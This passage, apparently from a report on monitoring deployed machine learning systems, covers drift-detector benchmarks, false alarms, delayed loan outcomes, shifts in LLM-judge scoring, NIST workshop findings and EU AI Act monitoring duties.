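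Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested for false alarms. He drew 30 daily batches at random from a census dataset with 14 inputs, so any alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on an average of 12.2 days with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. A small lender that followed Amazon's hourly schedule might well receive fewer than 50 applications an hour.

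KS tests gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average, whatever the batch size. They also did best at detecting a real change. When Singh gradually raised people's recorded ages by up to 20 years, KS tests detected the change on as many as 90% of days. This experiment favoured tests that examine one input at a time, because only one input changed.

Singh's tables show identical results with and without a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run. They therefore don't support his conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. Without any correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about half of all days, far more than he observed, so the software may have been applying a correction in both cases.

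Other detectors use the model's errors instead of its inputs. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared both kinds on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall (the share of changes detected) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives average scores after sudden changes for five detectors, of which only ABCD(X) uses the inputs alone.

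| Detector | Input columns reordered | High values of one input removed | One class made rarer | Correct answer changed for one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GMA | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column is concept drift, where ABCD(X) scored zero, as the loan calculation would lead us to expect. Cerqueira and colleagues also attribute its weak results on class changes to the fact that it doesn't have access to the correct answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because making one class rarer usually changes the mix of inputs too. Removing all the high values of an input certainly changes the mix. ABCD(X) missed nearly all of both kinds of change, so a detector that uses inputs can still miss changes in them.

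Detectors that used the model's errors did better on concept drift, but the best score was only 0.37. They achieved this even though they received the correct answer immediately after every prediction. GMA detected almost every change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. The test was harder in one respect than monitoring a frozen model, because the model kept learning from new cases, so its errors could fade before a detector had enough evidence.

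The choice of model also affects these results. Cerqueira and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors was largely the same for five kinds of model on one dataset, but the Page-Hinkley detector scored 0.78 with one of them and no more than 0.06 with the other four. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found an even larger difference on one artificial dataset. DDM, a detector that raises an alarm when the error rate climbs, gave a false alarm about once every 238,000 records with one model and once every 1,400 with another. It was the best of three detectors with the first model and the worst with the second, by a measure that combined false alarms, delay and missed changes.

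Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, using one simple type of model to make the comparison fairer. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. Page-Hinkley was competitive overall in this comparison, but Cerqueira and colleagues found it ineffective even after tuning. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so a company would do better to test detectors on its own model than to pick the winner of a published comparison. Both teams found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones.

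In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object to drift detection itself, arguing that what looks like drift depends on which records an analyst compares. In their example, an average rises steadily from 0 to 10. An analyst who splits the period in half will find that the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, although the start and end differ by about 10. In real data, nobody knows when the true change happened, so analysts can rarely check whether an alarm was right.

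Researchers often evaluate drift detectors by showing that a model predicts better when it retrains after alarms. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that the improvement may come from using fresher data, and their results on electricity prices support this. A simple model was 76.3% accurate on its own and 82.4% accurate when it restarted after each DDM alarm, but repeating the last correct answer, with no model at all, was 84.8% accurate. Recent data were so informative that using them for almost any reason would have helped.

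Their criticism applies most to studies of that kind. It applies less to a lender with an alarm on its measured error rate, because a rise from 8% to 12% matters even if no one knows exactly when it began.

### When inputs change and accuracy holds

Rabanser and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods clearly detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate on the new photographs. The methods also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had treated the two sets as interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the shift made no important difference to accuracy.

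Rabanser and colleagues propose telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by obtaining correct answers for the new cases that look least like the old ones. If the model does badly on those cases, the shift is probably harmful. This method needs far fewer correct answers than checking every case, but it does not work for pure concept drift, where no case looks unusual.

Kore and colleagues studied a natural example of drift, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020 and a model that detects 14 conditions. Their monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs and tested whether recent X-rays differed from earlier ones. It detected a change, with some delay, when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, and again when the wave ended, although the model's average AUC barely changed.

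Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect data drift. Most hospitals, however, care about drift mainly because it might harm accuracy, and by that standard the alarm was unnecessary. It might still have been useful, because the accuracy measurements could have missed a problem. The correct answers used to measure accuracy came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and they could have become less reliable if the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a decline in one of them. But the researchers ran the test repeatedly without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could explain some of the alarms.

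Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients on purpose. Their monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. They couldn't explain this difference. With samples of 500 X-rays, the monitor missed even a 50% increase in male patients. With 4,000 X-rays, which a small hospital might take months to collect, it didn't detect the increase until it reached 40%.

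In other cases, the model's performance does drop when the alarm goes off. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks X-rays to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. When the researchers switched to images from another manufacturer's equipment or from patients of a different age, a monitor based on the KS test detected the change and the model's AUC fell. A hospital that gets an alarm therefore has to check some cases to find out whether the model has become less accurate.

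### Monitoring generated text

A chatbot's inputs and outputs are sentences, which are hard to sort into bins. Nigenda and colleagues suggest turning each text into numbers, as in the endpoint checks described earlier, and measuring how similar new texts are, on average, to those in the training data. The system raises an alert if that average falls below a threshold.

Measuring the average similarity between new questions and the training data can detect an unfamiliar subject but may miss a change in the mix of familiar ones. Suppose half of a shop's training questions were about deliveries and half about refunds, and customers now ask only about refunds. Each refund question is still similar to half of the training data and unlike the other half, so the average may not change. The method also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

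A team can measure a chatbot's answers by repeating a fixed set of questions, as outsiders do with hosted models. A clear drop in the score suggests a problem with the chatbot or the software around it, but a fixed test can't detect that customers have begun asking something new. People can detect that by reviewing a random sample of real conversations, which is slow and expensive.

Many teams therefore have a second language model score the answers, which is known as "LLM as a judge". The judge can score thousands of answers a day, but it can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals. The new version gave one identical score to 93% of them, and 59% of the proposals in the old top 30% dropped out of it. Picking a new top 30% at random would have replaced about 70%. Anyone who followed only the scores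 would have mistaken the change of judge for a change in the proposals.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the system has changed or the judge that scores its answers has. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some fixed examples, called anchors, that people have already scored. The judge rescores the anchors from time to time. If its scores for live answers fall but its scores for the anchors don't, the judge hasn't changed, so the paper attributes the fall to the system. If the anchor scores move as well, the judge has changed.

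This reasoning has a gap because, as *PromptOps* (2026) points out, an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases it scores change. Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60. The chatbot gives customers the new period, but the judge's instructions still say 30 days, so it marks correct answers as wrong. Its scores for the old anchors stay the same, so the team blames the chatbot.

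Combining the methods makes it easier to tell these cases apart. The table shows what each method would find in four situations where the judge's scores for live answers have fallen. People do the scoring in the last two columns.

| What happened | Judge's scores for anchors | Fixed test of the chatbot | Review of live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot got worse | Same | Worse | Worse |
| Customers ask harder questions | Same | Same | Worse |
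| A new version of the judge is stricter | Lower | Same | Same |
| The judge applies an outdated policy | Same | Same | Same |

In the last case, the team should correct the judge's instructions, but *PromptOps* warns that this can make the judge worse at scoring cases it used to handle well. The team can check for this by rerunning the judge on the anchors, but it must first rescore any anchors about refunds, because the people who scored them also applied the 30-day policy.

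## Why continuous monitoring is hard to run

Someone has to set up the methods described above and respond to their alarms. Many of the methods also need someone to supply correct answers, which may not exist yet. These demands may help explain why 45% of practitioners in the 2024 production survey named monitoring as a challenge.

Researchers have published little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. In a 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of monitoring tools. These commercial tools may work well, but their makers have published little evidence of it. Academic publications described 24 of the approaches and tools, 21 of them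 with an evaluation. Eight of those evaluations were done in live production, five of them by industry teams.

None of the 94 sources described monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data to the business decision. Only two described monitoring concept drift directly, although others tracked accuracy, which concept drift would lower. The review found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating faults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers by much the same team, concluded that automated and customisable solutions were scarce and that the literature often overlooked practitioners' difficulties.

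Many companies may not monitor their models at all. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites earlier research in which most deployed models had no monitoring. The monitoring that did exist tended to focus on the model's inputs, which a team can check without waiting to learn the correct answers.

### Waiting for the correct answers

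Suppose 8% of the loans that a lender grants normally go bad, and the share rises to 12% after a jump in interest rates. The number of loan outcomes the lender needs to detect this rise is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88))² / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 405

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The square roots account for chance variation in outcomes before and after the rise. The formula assumes the lender knows the original 8% exactly. If the lender must estimate that figure from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 880 loans in each sample.

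If the lender needs a year to learn whether a borrower will default, the alarm comes at least a year late. A small lender waits even longer, because it takes more time to grant 405 loans:

| Loans granted per month | Time to grant 405 loans | Time from the rise to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,050 | 3 days | About 12 months |
| 405 | 1 month | 13 months |
| 135 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 34 | 12 months | 24 months |

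Refreshing a dashboard every minute would not bring any of these dates forward. At 405 loans a month, the lender grants about 5,300 loans before the alarm, and roughly 210 of them go bad because of the rise. Even then, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing the rise.

Operators never observe some of the outcomes they need to check a model's predictions. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if its model starts to turn away good borrowers, it can't detect this from the outcomes of the loans it granted. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects and see how many repay, but some of them would probably default.

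For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and co-workers interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production and found that their most frequent data problem was delayed feedback, where the correct answers arrive late. One engineer always waited at least two weeks for correct answers and sometimes never received them. Another spent two to three years building a system in which people labelled live data. One company had junior analysts label the data, but their labels often conflicted and the company did not know how to reconcile them. Engineers who had worked on recommendation systems had an easier time, because users click on or dismiss a suggestion almost at once.

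Errors in the data, such as missing or corrupted records, came second in that ranking, and natural drift came last. The engineers were not very worried about natural drift because they retrained their models often, in one case every hour. One engineer couldn't think of an example when asked. The ranking is some evidence that data faults troubled these teams more than changes in the world did, but it comes from a small group interviewed before chatbots became widespread. Frequent retraining also works less well when outcomes take a long time to arrive. If loan outcomes take a year, even a model retrained this morning has learned only from loans at least a year old.

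Tracking an early sign of default can shorten the wait. Suppose a quarter of the borrowers who will default miss their first monthly payment, and nobody else does. If defaults rise from 8% to 12%, missed first payments rise from 2% to 3%. The lender needs about 1,750 loans to detect this smaller change, but it can check each loan after one month instead of 12. At 405 loans a month, it would detect the change after a little over five months instead of 13.

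A substitute like this is reliable only while its relation to the real outcome stays the same. If borrowers start to default because they lose their jobs halfway through the year, they will still make the first payment, and the early signal will not change. The lender has to wait for the final outcomes to check whether the relation still holds.

### Too many alarms

Inputs are available immediately, but monitoring them can produce many false alarms. Suppose a lender's model uses 200 features (inputs such as income and age), and a monitor tests each one daily at the 1% significance level. Even if no feature has changed, the monitor will raise about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the features vary independently, at least one false alarm will occur on 87% of days. If four real faults also occur each year and each raises one alarm, only about one alarm in 180 will be real.

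With a Bonferroni correction, which here divides the 1% by 200, the lender will get a false alarm only about once every 100 days. But this correction only deals with chance, and large datasets also produce alarms about real changes that are too small to matter. The table shows how large a difference the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs before it becomes significant:

| Cases in each window | 5% level | 1% level | 1% level, corrected for 200 features |
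|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

With 100,000 cases in each window, even the strictest test raises an alarm if the share of applicants who earn $3,000 a month or less moves from 40% to 41.1%. That share could easily vary as much between an ordinary week and a holiday week. A monitor that tests real features at the 1% level will therefore probably raise more than two alarms a day.

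False alarms were the most common difficulty raised in the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in several years that had justified getting up at night. Another said new colleagues panicked during their first turn on call. That company had a second person shadow each shift and was developing a model to learn which alerts people acted on. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), a later paper by the same team, reports that engineers with too many false alarms silenced their alerts, which could hide real drops in performance.

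A team catches a failure only if its monitor raises an alarm and someone investigates it. Suppose a sensitive monitor raises an alarm for 95% of failures, but the team has time to investigate only one alarm in ten, chosen at random. The team then catches 9.5% of failures. If a less sensitive monitor raises an alarm for only 60% of failures, but raises few enough alarms that the team can investigate them all, the team catches 60%. It still misses the other 40%, however carefully it investigates, because those failures raise no alarm.

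A simple comparison of costs can make the sensitive monitor look better than it is, because it assumes that people check every alarm with equal care. If an investigation costs $50 and a missed failure costs $100,000, a lender could in theory afford up to 2,000 false alarms for every failure it catches. The interviews suggest that people stop paying attention long before the 2,000th alarm.

Choosing a threshold is also difficult because someone has to decide how much change matters. An engineer interviewed in 2022 said the obstacle was that nobody knew what values should trigger an alert, not the software. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers usually use their own judgement to write rules, such as one that sends an alert when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Such a rule avoids the problem of large samples because it specifies a change that someone considers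 important. But engineers often record their reasons only in Slack messages or personal notes, so a colleague who takes over the model may not know whether the 10% came from an analysis or a guess.

### Normal readings during a failure

Monitoring can also miss serious problems. In *The State of AI Reliability* (Sekuj, 2026), a survey published in March 2026, 61% of respondents reported data incidents in which the metrics they monitored looked normal during a critical problem; 47% said this happened sometimes and 14% said often. Monte Carlo, the monitoring company behind the 2024 survey of data professionals, ran the survey with CDO Magazine, a publication for data executives.

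The respondents were senior data and AI executives, most of them at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Neither Sekuj's summary nor CDO Magazine's *The State of AI Reliability* (2026) gives the number of respondents, so we can't calculate a margin of error. The 61% is a share of respondents, not incidents, and the incidents need not have affected an AI model.

Still, the finding is plausible, because such a case is easy to construct. Suppose a faulty join in the lender's database matches each applicant with someone else's debts. No values are missing and each column looks the same as before, so a monitor that checks one column at a time will detect nothing wrong while the model scores applicants using the wrong debts.

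Sekuj also reports that 72% of organisations that detected problems days later than acceptable suffered significant or severe business impact, compared with 22% of those that detected them at an acceptable speed. Late detection probably increases the damage. But executives may also be more likely to call detection unacceptably late when their organisation suffered heavy losses, so the gap may overstate how much faster detection would help. Monte Carlo sells faster detection, so it has an interest in attributing the whole gap to late detection.

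### From an alarm to a repair

A correct alarm helps only if someone can act on it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected obstacles of this kind for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers, with particular attention to generative AI. The workshop comments are a good guide to what experts find difficult, but the researchers did not measure how often each obstacle led to an undetected or unrepaired failure.

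One of the most basic obstacles is that nobody may be responsible for acting on an alarm. Workshop participants asked who should fix a problem once a monitor has found it, and said the plan for dealing with an anomaly was often unclear. At the lender whose web form switched from monthly to yearly income, a data engineer sees the jump in incomes. But only the web team can change the form, only the model's owners can switch to an older model, and only a senior manager can stop lending in the meantime. If the lender has not agreed in advance who decides, it may keep approving bad loans after a correct alarm while these groups discuss what to do.

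Some companies in the 2022 interviews had a partial solution, which was to put one engineer on call for each model, usually for a week or two, to open a ticket for every problem. This made someone responsible for every alarm, but there were often more tickets than the engineers could handle. Some companies also committed to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy, below which everyone agreed that the system was broken. Such a standard settles the argument over when to act, but it is harder to apply to loans because the lender won't know this month's accuracy until next year.

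Diagnosis often requires data that belong to different teams. In the example from Leest and colleagues, page visits by younger users suddenly dropped. To find out why, an engineer would need to know how recent the stored data were, whether the pipeline had logged errors, which marketing campaigns were running and what competitors were doing. At a large company, that could mean asking four departments. In Monte Carlo's survey, only 19% of respondents had a unified way of monitoring data and AI systems, 37% had separate approaches with limited integration, and 9% monitored neither.

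Privacy rules can block access to the most useful evidence. A conversation log may show exactly how a chatbot went wrong, but it may also contain a customer's medical history or bank details. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that companies may be unable to share such logs legally without consent, and that their promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. In 2025, privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's engineers in their search for the faults in Claude. A company can store summaries instead of conversations, but an average over 20,000 customers may hide a fault that affects 20 of them.

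A company that rents its model can't see what the provider has changed. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before employees use them. The customer may detect a change in the model's answers by using a fixed set of test questions, but if the cause is a server fault at the provider, it can only report the fault, switch to another model or wait. A company also can't monitor systems it doesn't know about, such as a chatbot that employees use for work through personal accounts.

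Human review can find errors that automatic checks miss, but it is expensive. Suppose a shop wants to detect a rise in its chatbot's error rate from 8% to 12%. Reviewers would need to read about 405 conversations, which takes 34 hours at five minutes each. At $40 an hour, one review costs about $1,350. A monthly review would cost about $16,000 a year, a weekly one $70,000 and a daily one nearly $500,000. These costs double if two people review every conversation to measure how often they disagree.

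The people who pay for monitoring may also see little benefit from it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that vendors have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that companies have few incentives to report incidents. A manager can easily see the $70,000 the shop spends on reviewers, but not the refunds it avoids when they catch an error early.

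### What a legal duty to monitor adds

A law can require companies to monitor their AI systems without giving them a method that works. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, including companies that develop models to assess people's creditworthiness. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to them, these providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on their systems' performance, and must follow it throughout the systems' lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. The article does not specify which statistical test to use, how many cases to analyse or how large a drop in accuracy requires action.

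A provider could therefore carefully follow a detailed plan and still learn about a rise in defaults 13 months after the rise began. The provider may also depend on others for its evidence. If it sells its credit model to 30 banks, the banks hold the repayment records, and without those records the provider can analyse little more than inputs and predictions.

Rao and colleagues cite memorandum M-25-21, from the US Office of Management and Budget, for federal agencies' continuous-monitoring requirements. Participants in the workshops, some of whom worked for those agencies, asked how often they should monitor and whether "continuous" really means continuous. They also said that no standards existed for judging monitoring after deployment. An agency could therefore meet a requirement to monitor by running a check every hour, even if that check can't detect the failures most likely to harm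 the public.

### When periodic checks are enough

How often to check depends on how quickly harm builds up and how soon new evidence arrives. If a fault can begin at any time, the average wait until the next check is half the interval between checks. Suppose a fault occurs twice a year and costs a company $1,000 for each day it lasts. With weekly checks, the average wait is three and a half days, so the faults cost $7,000 a year before anyone notices them. Hourly checks would save nearly all of that, but if they required $50,000 of extra engineering time, the company would do better to check weekly. If the fault cost $20,000 a day, hourly checks would save about $140,000 and be worth the expense.

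Checking the lender's default rate more often would help very little. At 405 loans a month, the lender waits 13 months for enough outcomes, and checking daily instead of monthly would raise the alarm only about two weeks sooner on average. Daily checks could also cause more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a monthly test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about once every 20 months. Running the same test every day, on a separate batch of loans each time, would give about 18 false alarms a year.

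Some failures need constant monitoring. A broken data feed can corrupt thousands of applications in a day, and the share of Claude requests that went to the wrong servers in 2025 jumped after a single routine change. Simple rules, such as an alert when a column disappears or half the incomes are missing, can detect many pipeline faults within minutes and rarely raise false alarms. The engineers interviewed in 2022 found such basic data checks useful, even those frustrated with more elaborate monitoring. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that real-time monitoring is more common for generative AI, where software may have to block a harmful answer before a user sees it, and that scheduled monitoring is more common for traditional models.

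A company can also tie checks to events. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether the timing of checks should depend on the calendar or on events, and for many systems it makes sense to use both. The lender could check its data feeds every hour and its default rate every month, and run an extra review whenever interest rates jump, the web team changes the application form or a provider announces a new version. Because these reviews start from a known change, the lender doesn't have to work backwards from an alarm. But a form change will only trigger a review if the web team tells the model's owners about it, which it failed to do earlier.
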